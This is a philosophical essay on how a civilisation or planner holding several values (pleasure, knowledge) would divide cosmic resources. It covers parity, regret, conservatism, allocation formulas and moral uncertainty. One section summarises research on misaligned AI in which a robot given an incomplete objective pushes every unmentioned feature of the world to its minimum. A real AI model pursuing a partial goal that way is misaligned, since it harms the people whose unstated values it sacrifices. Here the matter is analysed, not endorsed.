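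Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. Ashraf has two maximal options and no optimal one. Sen thinks it is perfectly reasonable to choose either.

The same thing can happen with galaxies. Suppose a planner is confident that a unit of knowledge is worth between two and four units of pleasure, but can't be more precise.

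| Plan | Pleasure | Knowledge | Value if knowledge counts double | Value if knowledge counts fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Scholars | 10 | 30 | 70 | 130 |
| Lazy scholars | 10 | 20 | 50 | 90 |

Hedonium is worth more than the lazy scholars at every rate in the range, so the planner can reject the lazy scholars. Neither hedonium nor the hard-working scholars are worth more than the other at every rate, so both are maximal. This is still optimising, although it ends with a shortlist. If the range were much wider, the shortlist might include nearly every plan anyone has seriously proposed, and the ranking would have little use.

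Sen pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. One probably was better, but the ass should have eaten either rather than starve. A civilisation is in much less of a hurry, so if a gap in its ranking comes from unfinished reasoning, it can keep thinking. But Sen believes that some gaps remain when the reasoning is complete, and further delay would not close them.

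### One extra star

If the planner can't say that either hedonium or the scholars would be better, perhaps the two plans are equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out an argument against this, which she calls the small-improvement argument. Applied to the two plans, it goes like this:

1. The hedonium plan is neither better nor worse than the scholars plan.
2. The hedonium plan with one extra star is better than the original hedonium plan.
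3. The hedonium plan with one extra star is not better than the scholars plan.
4. Therefore the two original plans are not equally good.

If two uses of a galaxy were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But suppose one of them uses the galaxy to produce bliss. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it is hard to believe that devoting one more star to bliss would make that use the better one.

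Philosophers explain such cases in four ways, all compatible with the table. One view is that a unit of knowledge is worth an exact amount of pleasure, perhaps 3.1 units, but the planner doesn't know the amount. Another is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so there is no fact about which exact rate is correct. A third is that the two plans are incomparable. Chang's view is that they are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

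Chang's reply to the first view is most convincing for simple matters of taste. You may find that coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It would be odd to insist that one of them tastes better to you without your knowing it. Planners can't judge the value of a galaxy with the same authority, and they could well be ignorant of it. If so, more research might shorten the list.

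Chang argues that the two plans are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Removing stars from the hedonium plan one at a time eventually leaves a plan with a single star. Everyone who values knowledge can compare that plan with the scholars, because it is clearly worse. If adding back one star can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the full hedonium plan must be comparable with the scholars too. This looks suspiciously like the argument that removing one hair never makes anyone bald. Chang replies to that worry separately, but several philosophers still reject Chang's argument.

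The difference between parity and incomparability matters to Chang because she thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options. Sen thinks a choice is justified if no available option is better. Sen's standard seems sufficient for the planner. Under Chang's, the planner would have to treat both plans as unjustified if they were incomparable, and the stars would burn out in the meantime.

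Gaps do cause trouble when choices come in a series. Suppose a civilisation has built hedonium worth 100. It converts the galaxy to scholars, losing a few stars in the process, and ends up with 9 units of pleasure and 29 of knowledge. This is worth between 67 and 125, a range that includes 100, so the change was permissible. Later it converts the galaxy back, and the remaining stars support hedonium worth only 95. Since 95 also lies between 67 and 125, that change was permissible too. After two permissible changes, the civilisation has less hedonium than it started with and nothing else to show for it.

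The obvious remedy is to stick to the first choice. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create new reasons for one of them by committing themselves to it. John Broome thinks people may change their minds so long as they disown the earlier decision, even if they end up worse off. Both proposals are easier to apply to one person choosing a career, the usual example, than to a civilisation that lasts a billion years, because its later members could fairly say that they never committed themselves to the first choice.

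Caspar Hare found a related problem with risk, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Suppose one policy produces hedonium if a coin lands heads and scholars if it lands tails, with an extra star either way. A second policy does the reverse, with no extra star. Whichever way the coin lands, the two results are on a par. But both policies offer an even chance of each kind of galaxy, and only the first adds a star, so Hare would choose the first. That seems right, and it means that a planner whose ranking has gaps can't judge policies only by comparing their results in each possible case.

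### Does regret show that there are many goods?

Some pluralists think that hard choices are evidence for pluralism. In an example from Michael Stocker, you can spend the day lying on a beach, which would be very pleasant, or discussing philosophy, which would teach you only a little. You rightly choose the beach, but it still seems reasonable to regret the understanding you missed. It would be silly, though, to choose a large milkshake over a medium one and regret missing the medium one, because the large one has everything the medium one has. Stocker concludes that regretting a correct choice makes sense only if the lost good was of a different kind.

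Hurka (1996) argued that you can rationally regret losing a good even when you gain more of the same kind, because the good you lost was a different *instance*. If you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another, you should give the ten, but you can reasonably regret that the other person got nothing. Hooker (1996) thought this proved that rational regret doesn't entail pluralism. Stocker, replying in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, agreed that regret could be rational in this case, but only if more than one value was involved. One reason to side with Stocker is that, for a hedonist, pleasure matters equally whoever has it. You may feel sorry for the person who missed out, but by the hedonist's standard the ten units fully make up for the five.

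Hurka's example also applies poorly to the choice of how to use galaxies. If a civilisation builds hedonium, the scholars it might have created never exist, so nobody has missed out. A hedonist would have to regret the absence of a particular kind of pleasure, such as the thrill of discovery, which feels nothing like steady bliss. A hedonist could feel this regret, but thinking that the thrill matters apart from how pleasant it is seems close to pluralism.

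Monists can also say that people regret having to choose at all, and mistake this for regret about what they chose. Heathwood's example of a larger and a smaller milkshake counts against that explanation, because people have to choose there too, and nobody regrets missing the smaller one.

The most defensible versions of monism and pluralism have moved closer together. A monist can hold that pleasure is the only basic good but comes in kinds whose differences matter, which would explain the regret. A pluralist can hold that separate goods contribute to a broader standard, which would explain how we compare them. Philosophical talent, for instance, is partly originality and partly knowledge of past philosophers, and an appointments committee can ask which candidate has more talent overall. The standard depends on the goods that make it up, so it isn't a deeper good that gives them their value.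 No such standard for the use of galaxies has a familiar name, but Chang allows it to be just a list of everything relevant to the choice. A planner with such a list would know what to consider, but would still need to work out how much each item should count.

### Honouring a value

So far we have assumed that if something is valuable, we should want as much of it as possible. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this promoting a value. He distinguishes it from honouring a value, which means respecting it in your own conduct even if that leaves less of it overall. For example, if breaking a promise would get five other people to keep theirs, someone who promotes promise-keeping would break the promise, but someone who honours promise-keeping would not.

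T. M. Scanlon thinks friendship is like this too. Betraying one friend to make several new ones would show that you didn't understand what was valuable about friendship. Elizabeth Anderson makes a similar point about parents, who don't love an "aggregate child collective" and wouldn't sacrifice one child to benefit it. In another of Anderson's examples, you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks you should ask what you owe your mother and your friend, and that asking which is worth more overall serves no purpose.

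Chang answers that we sometimes have to make such comparisons. A curator in a burning museum has to decide which paintings to carry out, even though, as Anderson says, ranking every work of art would be a foolish way to spend a life. Chang also points out that options can differ in how well they *respect* a value, whatever their results, so someone who honours values can still compare plans.

Honouring a value may require using very little of the endowment. A civilisation could honour knowledge by never deceiving the minds it creates, and friendship by never manufacturing loyal companions to order. Neither rule gives it a reason to settle any galaxies, and a civilisation that honoured every value and promoted none could leave the universe empty. Most people would probably want to promote some values, such as happiness, and honour others. A planner acting for them would first discard plans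 that involved betrayal or deception, and then look for the best of the remaining plans.

### Keeping what is already there

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. You can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not merely for the amount of value in it. You can also value it because of its special relation to you, as you might value a worn family table more than a finer one. In either case, a better replacement doesn't fully make up for the loss.

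Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, replies that many of these cases are compatible with maximising. If a thing's history adds to its value, the old table may be worth more than the new one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the bias on people's attachments to things in their lives, and notes that these attachments are painful to break.

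These accounts would protect very different numbers of stars. Quigley's gives people a reason to keep the Sun and the constellations, but hardly any reason to spare a star that nobody has ever picked out. Fewer than ten thousand stars are visible to the naked eye, so a civilisation that left them all alone would give up about a billionth of a billionth of the stars within reach. But if every star is valuable as the particular thing it is, Cohen's bias applies to all 10²² of them, and a civilisation would need a much stronger reason to take any apart.

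Stars are also hard to conserve because they burn up their own fuel. Engineers might be able to make the Sun last longer by removing some of its matter, since smaller stars burn more slowly. Someone who valued the Sun as it is would have to choose between letting it burn out naturally and changing it to extend its life.

Cohen's bias would also apply to whatever a civilisation had already built. It would stop wasteful switching between hedonium and scholars, because a plan that is merely on a par with the existing one does not justify destroying what is there. But it would protect a poor first choice as well. If pleasure has any value, the bias would favour keeping a galaxy already full of hedonium as it is, even after its builders had decided that scholars would have been somewhat better.

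## How would a process optimising for several values divide the resources?

Suppose a planner has nothing to conserve and can rank every possible use of the endowment. How it divides the resources depends on how its values combine, and especially on how much one more unit of a good is worth when there is already plenty of it. The number of values is a poor guide to the result, so even a planner with twenty values may not build a very mixed universe.

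In an invented example, a planner has 100 units of resources and values two things, bliss (B) and knowledge (K). One unit of resources makes one unit of either, and V is the value of the result. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can yet measure bliss or knowledge like this. A planner who cared only about experience would turn all 100 units into bliss.

The planner can always find the best split by comparing the goods' marginal values. The marginal value of a good is what one more unit of it would add. If knowledge has a higher marginal value than bliss, the planner should move resources from bliss to knowledge until the two marginal values are equal. If they never become equal, everything goes to one good, which economists call a corner solution.

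### Adding the goods up

The simplest rule adds the goods at a fixed rate, for example V = B + 0.9K, where B is units of bliss and K is units of knowledge. One more unit of bliss always adds more value than one more unit of knowledge, so the planner makes 100 units of bliss, for a value of 100. An even split would be worth 95. The planner values knowledge for its own sake, but it uses the resources exactly as a hedonist would.

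If knowledge counts for 1.1 instead of 0.9, the planner makes 100 units of knowledge, worth 110, and no bliss. A planner with twenty goods and a fixed rate for each would still produce only the one with the highest rate.

The rate depends on how efficiently the planner can produce each good, as well as on its values. Hurka points out that "knowledge is worth more than pleasure" has no strict meaning until somebody chooses units for both, and that a different choice can reverse the ratio. Measuring value per unit of resources avoids this problem but makes the rate depend on efficiency. If someone discovered how to produce knowledge with a fifth fewer resources, the rate would rise from 0.9 to 1.125, and the planner would switch every galaxy from bliss to knowledge even though its values had not changed.

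A planner can also end up spending everything on one good by ranking it infinitely above the others. Some philosophers have ranked virtue above pleasure in this way. Hurka objects that this would make a virtuous life of unremitting agony overwhelmingly good, and better than a slightly less virtuous life of ecstasy. Anyone who accepted the ranking would spend the whole endowment on virtue and nothing on pleasure, even though they counted pleasure as a good.

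### When each unit adds less than the last

Now suppose that both goods have diminishing returns, with V = √B + 0.5√K. The marginal value of bliss is 1/(2√B), and that of knowledge is 1/(4√K). They are equal when √B = 2√K, or B = 4K. The planner therefore makes 80 units of bliss and 20 of knowledge, for a value of 8.94 + 2.24, or about 11.2, compared with 10 for bliss alone.

Knowledge has half the weight of bliss under this rule, but it still gets a fifth of the resources. With 99 units of bliss and one of knowledge, another unit of knowledge would add about four times as much value as another unit of bliss.

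Hurka calls this sort of rule "balancing", because the value of more knowledge compared with more pleasure depends on how much of each you already have. He offers it as an improvement on merely adding pleasure and knowledge together, which can count a life of mindless pleasure as ideal if the pleasure is intense enough. He admits that balancing doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the example, 125 units of bliss with no knowledge are worth as much as the best mixture of 100 units, so a moderately larger supply of bliss makes up for complete ignorance.

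Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) combined this idea with facts about human abilities, using the economist's indifference graph, which plots combinations of goods that are equally valuable. Someone who pursues many things may master none of them, although different pursuits can also help each other. Hurka concluded that moderate specialisation is best for most people. A civilisation faces less risk of mastering nothing, because it can put physicists in one galaxy and musicians in another and still have plenty of both.

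Some people have the opposite preference and would rather reach a high level of one good, no matter which, than a middling level of several. A rule like V = B² + K² has this effect, because each extra unit of a good adds more value than the one before. An even split scores 5,000 and either good alone scores 10,000, so the planner again puts everything into one good, despite caring equally about both.

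### When the goods need each other

A third rule multiplies the goods, for example V = B^0.8 × K^0.2. One more unit of bliss adds 0.8V/B and one more unit of knowledge adds 0.2V/K. These gains are equal when the split is 80 to 20, so that is again the best split, and V is about 60.6. But under this rule, bliss alone scores zero, however much of it there is.

The main philosophical reason for accepting such a rule is Moore's principle of organic unities, on which things can be worth more or less together than apart. The principle doesn't require the multiplied rule, which is a radical version that makes each part worthless without the other. A moderate version values the parts separately and adds a bonus for the combination, as in V = B + 0.5K + √(BK). Without the last term, the planner would make only bliss. With it, the best split is about 72 units of bliss and 28 of knowledge, where the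 marginal values are equal. That split scores 131, compared with 100 for bliss alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether the extra value belongs to the whole or whether the parts become more valuable when combined. Hurka shows that the total can come out the same either way, so the planner can ignore the dispute. Where the parts are located does matter, because Hurka finds a claim of organic unity plausible only when the parts have some significant relation. Without that condition, the formulas would allow 80 galaxies of ignorant bliss and 20 of joyless scholars, even if the two groups never met. With it, organic unities are mainly a reason to put both goods into the same lives.

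The radical version also has trouble with lives that lack one of the goods. Alexander Sarch imagines someone who can't feel pleasure or pain but achieves many remarkable goals. That life seems better than an equally joyless one spent watching paint dry, but multiplying the goods gives both lives a value of zero. Hurka adds a Picasso who paints only for money and gets all his pleasure from other things. His life still seems considerably better than if he had earned the same money by counting blades of grass. Hooker likewise argues in *The Elements of Well-Being* (2015) that pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy can each improve a life without being combined with the others.

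Even the moderate version is hard to establish. Aristotle presumably enjoyed what he took to be his knowledge of the laws of motion, and his life would have been better if his physics had been right. Multiplication and the bonus both predict this, but so does simple addition, since he lacked one of the goods. To show that there was a bonus, we would have to judge that he lost more than the value of the missing knowledge by itself, and Hurka doubts we can make such a fine judgement. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle itself, partly through the example of schadenfreude, or pleasure in someone else's misfortune.

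### Goods that are soon satisfied

Some goods can contribute only a limited amount of value. Suppose that V = B + 10(1 − e^(−K)), so that knowledge can never contribute more than 10. The marginal value of knowledge is 10e^(−K), which starts at 10 and falls to 1, the marginal value of bliss, when K is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The planner gives knowledge 2.3 units, which supply nine tenths of the value knowledge could have, and turns the other 97.7 into bliss, for a total value of 106.7. With a budget of 10,000 units, it would still give knowledge 2.3.

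This rule suits things that a civilisation can achieve only once. Forethought's example of the first expedition to the South Pole is an extreme case, because almost all the value comes with the first success. Fundamental physics may be similar, if its value lies in the civilisation having worked it out once.

Someone might say that a future is worthless unless it contains a minimum amount of knowledge, but that beyond this minimum only bliss matters. If the minimum is 5 units, a planner with 100 units of resources makes 95 units of bliss, and one with 10,000 makes 9,995. Knowledge takes a tiny share of a large budget, as it does when the value placed on it is soon satisfied. But leaving it out makes the future worthless, as it does when the values of the two goods are multiplied together. If the minimum instead applies to each mind, so that every mind must spend 5 percent of its resources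 on understanding the world, knowledge takes 5 percent of the budget however large the budget is.

### When one thing supplies both

So far each unit of resources has produced either bliss or knowledge. A hybrid good is a single use of resources that produces a lot of both, such as a society whose members are very blissful and wise. Suppose one unit of resources can produce 0.9 units of bliss and 0.9 of knowledge, and V = B + K. A unit spent on the hybrid adds 1.8 to V, while a unit spent on either good alone adds 1. The planner therefore spends everything on the hybrid and gets 180, compared with 100 for specialising.

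This is another corner solution. The planner fills the universe with a single product, as it did under simple addition, but the product now contains both goods. The planner chooses the hybrid if its two yields add up to more than 1. If it yielded only 0.45 of each good, the planner would use specialised devices instead. With two equally weighted goods, a hybrid can at most double the total.

The appeal of the hybrid also depends on how the goods combine. Under the square-root rule, the planner would use it for everything and raise the score from 11.2 to 14.2. Under the multiplied rule, the score would rise from 60.6 to 90. But if knowledge is soon satisfied, the planner would put only about 5 units into the hybrid and the other 95 into pure bliss. Each unit put into the hybrid yields a tenth of a unit less bliss than a unit put into pure bliss, and after the first few units the extra knowledge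 doesn't make up for that loss.

A yield of 0.9 may be far too optimistic. Putting a bliss device and a research device in the same box produces only what they would have produced separately. A hybrid does better only if the same machinery serves both purposes, as it might if understanding something were itself pleasurable. If pleasure requires memory and expectation, as the semantic objection to hedonium suggests, a blissful mind may already contain much of what a scholar needs. But if a simple circuit is enough for pleasure, the resources needed to add a scholar's mind could instead run a great many more of those circuits. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that combined goods will offer little when the most efficient way to produce each value is highly specific. The prediction is about trade between people, but it applies equally to one planner with two values.

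### Beside a universe of pure bliss

A universe optimised for experience alone would contain 100 units of bliss and nothing else. The table compares it with the universes that the five rules recommend. Each row uses a different scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Best use of 100 units | Score | Score of pure bliss | Best use of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B + 0.9K | 100 bliss | 100 | 100 | 10,000 bliss |
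| √B + 0.5√K | 80 bliss, 20 knowledge | 11.2 | 10 | 8,000 bliss, 2,000 knowledge |
| B^0.8 × K^0.2 | 80 bliss, 20 knowledge | 60.6 | 0 | 8,000 bliss, 2,000 knowledge |
| B + 10(1 − e^(−K)) | 97.7 bliss, 2.3 knowledge | 106.7 | 100 | 9,997.7 bliss, 2.3 knowledge |
| B + K, with a hybrid | 90 bliss and 90 knowledge | 180 | 100 | 9,000 bliss and 9,000 knowledge |

The first planner uses the resources as a hedonist would. The fourth does nearly the same, and at the larger budget it devotes only one unit out of about 4,300 to knowledge. The second and third planners produce a fifth less bliss than a hedonist would, but the fifth produces only a tenth less, because the hybrid is nearly as good at producing bliss as a specialised device.

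The second and third planners build identical universes but disagree about the hedonist's universe of pure bliss. The second thinks it has 89 percent of the value of the best mixture, and the third thinks it has none. So you can't tell from what a planner builds how bad it would think the hedonist's universe was. If the hedonist gave up one unit in a hundred for knowledge, the third planner's score for that universe would rise from zero to about 39.5, nearly two thirds of the maximum.

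### As the budget grows

In the table, a larger budget changes the proportions only under the fourth rule, where knowledge falls from 2.3 percent of the total to 0.023 percent. A good's share can shrink like this even if the good has no ceiling, as long as its returns diminish faster than those of some other good.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a person who gets √x units of value from spending x dollars on ordinary needs, and 0.025 units from every dollar spent on simulated copies of themselves. The marginal value of spending on needs is 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 at $400. Someone with $10,000 would therefore spend $400, or 4 percent, on ordinary needs and the rest on copies. A dictator with $100 trillion would also spend only $400 on needs. More food and shelter would still make the dictator better off, but every dollar after the first 400 adds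 more value when spent on copies.

*Convergence and Compromise* states that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of the resources will go to whichever preferences have the slowest diminishing returns. Those preferences don't have to be linear. Suppose V = B^0.9 + 5.2√K, so that both goods have diminishing returns but the returns to knowledge diminish faster. With 100 units of resources, the best split is about 80 for B and 20 for knowledge. With a trillion times as much, knowledge gets about 5,300 of the 100 trillion units, which is more than before but a tiny share of the total.

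How strongly the planner cares about each good matters surprisingly little in the long run. For example, V = √K + 0.001B gives bliss a tiny weight. Knowledge has the higher marginal value until there are 250,000 units of it, so the planner would spend its first 250,000 units entirely on knowledge, and anyone who watched only this stage would probably conclude that it cared about nothing else. But if it had ten billion units, it would turn more than 99.99 percent of them into bliss.

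What a pluralist would build therefore depends on how the value of each good grows with resources, as well as on which goods are on the list. If pleasures add up across minds, and knowledge is valuable because a civilisation has it at all, almost everything will go to pleasure. If each mind's understanding counts separately, the value of both goods may grow in proportion to the resources spent on them. The planner is then back to adding the goods at a fixed rate, and will spend everything on whichever produces even slightly more value per unit of resources.

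The good that receives most of the resources need not be admirable. Forethought mentions people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. A weak desire of this kind would use little of an ordinary budget, but it could use most of a cosmic one if each extra galaxy or shrine mattered as much to the person as the last.

People don't clearly spend a larger share of their money on altruism as they get richer. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their combined wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 percent of that. The share would probably be larger if their altruistic wishes diminished more slowly than their selfish ones. Forethought's essay on public goods suggests that people tend to spend a fixed fraction on each kind of good, and that they rarely give a larger share when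 they learn that a charity achieves far more than they thought. The multiplied rule predicts this pattern. But people might also follow it because two parts of their mind have struck a bargain, since a standard model of bargaining multiplies the two sides' gains. In that case, the fixed fractions show how people settle an inner conflict rather than how they think the goods combine.

### What a pluralist can answer

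Pluralists could accept the result. The planner with the soon-satisfied good doesn't neglect knowledge, because it secures 90 percent of the value knowledge can offer. A civilisation could devote one galaxy to science, art and friendship and fill the rest with bliss, and if the value of those other goods levels off, little would be missing. But pluralists who find the other 20 billion galaxies empty can't give this answer, because their reaction implies that one galaxy's worth of the other goods was not enough.

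A second answer is that returns diminish at the same rate for all goods, as they do under the square-root rule, so each good's share stays the same however large the budget is. But pleasure, knowledge and beauty are very unlikely to all follow the same curve. The answer also depends on the planner starting with nothing, and the universe may already contain a great deal of each good.

On some theories, the value of a population is not simply a sum over its members. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) proved in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many of these theories come to agree with an additive theory when the background population, the individuals whom the choice doesn't affect, is large enough. One example is average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average wellbeing. If the background population is enormous, nothing we do moves the average much, so each new person counts for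 roughly the amount by which their wellbeing exceeds the average, and these amounts add up.

Something similar happens to the square-root planner. Suppose aliens beyond our reach already have a million units of bliss and a million of knowledge. One more unit of bliss would then add 0.0005 and one more unit of knowledge 0.00025, and spending 100 units hardly changes either figure. The planner would therefore put everything into bliss. If the aliens had a million units of bliss but no knowledge, it would put everything into knowledge. The multiplied rule has the same weakness if it applies to the totals for the whole universe.

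This is a serious problem for the second answer only if the background is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas's results concern wellbeing, not knowledge, and they require a larger background for a larger choice. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the actual background is at least substantially larger than the present and near-future human population. A background of about that size would be tiny beside 20 billion settled galaxies, so the argument works only if there are a great many aliens. Forethought thinks a vast number of alien civilisations very likely exist if the universe is as large as leading theories suggest.

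The pluralist could reply that only what our own civilisation adds should count. But then a discovery might be worth more because its discoverers came from Earth, which is hard to defend. Forethought adds that theories of this kind can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some.

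The most robust answer is to combine the goods within each life instead of across the universe. If a life is worth B^0.8 × K^0.2, where B and K are that person's own bliss and knowledge, then every life should contain both. The proportions stay the same whether there are a thousand lives or 10³⁸, and whatever the aliens have. The planner can't build one well-stocked library and devote all remaining resources to bliss, because each new mind needs knowledge of its own.

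This answer relies on organic unities, or at least on an efficient hybrid, so the doubts about both apply to it. The values of separate lives also still add up, so the planner should find the one kind of life that combines the goods most efficiently and repeat it in every galaxy, unless variety matters too, as it does on the Saturation View.

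## What is lost if the universe is optimised for the wrong theory?

A planner who repeats the best kind of life in every galaxy depends on having the right theory of what is best. If the theory leaves out something good, every galaxy will lack it. A planner who is unsure what has value therefore needs to know both how likely each theory is and how much they would lose by acting on the wrong one.

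### Leaving one thing off the list

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value can make a future almost worthless, even if its designers get the rest right. He imagined minds that had nearly all human values but lacked one. A mind without boredom might replay one highly optimised experience forever. Another might care about feelings but not about what they refer to, and so feel that it had made a discovery or found the perfect lover without having done either. A third might value everything except conscious experience, and make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. His *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities that the future must not lose.

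Hedonists would not see the first two cases as losses, since a mind replaying its best experience is what they hope for. The claim that these futures are ruined assumes that pluralism is true. It also assumes an optimiser that can remake everything within reach and won't produce the missing good as a by-product. Yudkowsky thinks most possible optimisers would explore only while it was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. Finally, the claim assumes that nothing else can make up for the missing good, as under the rule that multiplies goods together. If goods add up instead, leaving one out loses only what that good would have contributed. Yudkowsky accepts that only some omissions would ruin the future.

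*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more exact result. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one feature to raise another. Each feature has a minimum value.

Suppose the robot's final state leaves some unmentioned feature above its floor. The robot could still move resources from that feature to one it was told to increase, so the state can't be final. Every unmentioned feature must therefore end up at its floor.

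That may not matter much if the floors are high. A second theorem states when it does. Choose any level of value, however low. The robot will eventually push the world below that level if two conditions hold:

- At least one unmentioned feature has a low enough floor.
- The worlds that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

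One of their examples is a website whose owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but tell their software to maximise only the first two. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two features they choose.

The theorem doesn't apply very well to a galaxy of hedonium. Knowledge can't fall below zero, so leaving it off the list loses at most the value it would have had. If total value is a weighted sum of bliss and knowledge, with weights that favour bliss, the second condition fails, because giving up knowledge for bliss is always worthwhile. The theorem applies better to suffering, since there is no obvious limit to how much of it a civilisation could create. A civilisation that aimed only at discovery might create any amount of pain that made research faster.

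The person in the model can avoid the loss by repeatedly changing the robot's goal. At each stage, they name the features that would currently add the most value per unit of resources, and revise the goal before the robot goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the world so long as the robot doesn't waste resources, some features still matter more than others at the margin, and the person has time to react. But this person already knows what they value and only has trouble specifying all of it. Someone unsure whether knowledge matters would not know whether its disappearance was a reason to intervene. They might also be unable to intervene if they had already sent out self-copying probes at nearly the speed of light.

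### How many ways are there to go wrong?

*No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, applies similar reasoning to whole theories of value. Acting on the wrong theory can waste nearly everything, whether we build happiness machines when we should have built rich, striving lives, or the reverse. The essay uses gambles to measure such losses, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future we could realistically hope for is 1.

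Forethought suggests that the value of the future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In an illustration from its *Better Futures* series, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is close to zero.

Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9 percent of them scores 0.48. Only about one future in 65 scores at least half that much.

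These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same value, perhaps because a society's wisdom determines how well it does on each, the average future would score 1/6, over five times as much. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, Carl Shulman objected that if value depends on a great many factors, fixing one still leaves a future that fails on most of the rest. MacAskill replied that this is true if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five.

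The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers is never negative. Letting the factors fall below zero doesn't solve this, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a future that was terrible in two ways would count as good. Moorhouse said in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill set bad futures aside to keep their argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or unimportant. The figures therefore describe the ways good futures fall short, and anyone using them to make decisions needs to consider the risk of terrible futures separately.

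Moorhouse added that a low score on this scale can be misleading. A future with one hundred-thousandth of the best possible value might still be vastly better than the present world, and all the joy and discovery in it would be real.

### Good uses and the best use

On a linear view, a future can score well only if it uses most of the resources within reach and gets nearly as much value from them as possible. Suppose the best use of a star yields 100 units of value and a very good one yields 20. A civilisation that put every star to the very good use would lose four fifths of the value it could have had.

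Forethought thinks gaps like this are likely because value-efficiency is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are far better than almost all the others. Some of the evidence comes from experiences people have already had. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life, though Forethought doubts he would really have given up the ten years. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but that result depends on people being able to put numbers on remembered feelings. The stronger reason is that designers could choose from an astronomical number of arrangements, most of which would presumably be worth nothing.

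Forethought also argues that uncertainty alone about whether value-efficiency is fat-tailed makes the *expected* distribution fat-tailed. Suppose the best use has a 10 percent chance of being a thousand times as good as a decent one, and a 90 percent chance of being only twice as good. On average, the best use is then about 102 times as good. But on the same assumptions, the decent use achieves on average 45 percent of the value of the best one. The decent use therefore seems either nearly worthless or fairly good, depending on which of the two uses is the unit of value.

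A ceiling on value can make the planner's task easier only if it applies to what our own civilisation adds. If it applies to the whole universe, including distant aliens, it changes little because, as with the square-root planner, our additions would be too small beside what already exists for their value to level off. If it applies to our additions alone, a civilisation could make up for inefficient methods by using more resources, but Forethought finds that the result still depends on how the view treats bad things.

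| View | What a future needs to be close to the best |
|---|---|
| Linear | Nearly all the resources, in nearly the best use |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | The same in practice, if the universe is large and full of aliens |
| Ceiling on what we add, with goods and bads totalled separately | Plenty of good things and almost nothing bad |
| Ceiling on what we add, with bads subtracted from goods first | A moderate surplus of good over bad |

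Forethought calls the first three views fussy and the last one easygoing.

The third is fussy because small amounts of good and bad count for so much. Suppose value has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the ceiling. If the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, one star system full of suffering gets more than halfway to the floor. If a civilisation then fills all 10²² star systems within reach but makes one of them miserable, its good things are worth at most 1 and its bad things take away more than 0.5, so the future scores less than 0.5. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

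Most people would not think that one miserable system among 10²² happy ones halves the value of the universe. One could avoid this by subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling, but that has strange results too. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by some number of happy galaxies, would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one utopia around a single star would make that universe nearly as good as possible. A commenter on the summary proposed multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, since one more happy star barely changes the average. He added that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar theory, and that it shares other difficulties with the easygoing view. For example, if there is no limit to how bad the future could be, even a small chance of a terrible future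 may make extinction look preferable.

### Should an unsure planner hedge?

Suppose a planner is unsure whether hedonism or pluralism is true. For simplicity, assume that hedonium has no value under this form of pluralism, and that rich lives produce a fraction *h* of the pleasure hedonium would.

| Plan | Value if hedonism is true | Value if pluralism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1 | 0 |
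| Rich lives | *h* | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability the planner gives to hedonism being true. If they treat a loss of 1 as equally serious on both theories, hedonium has an expected value of *p* and rich lives have an expected value of *ph* + (1 − *p*). Hedonium is better when *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *h*).

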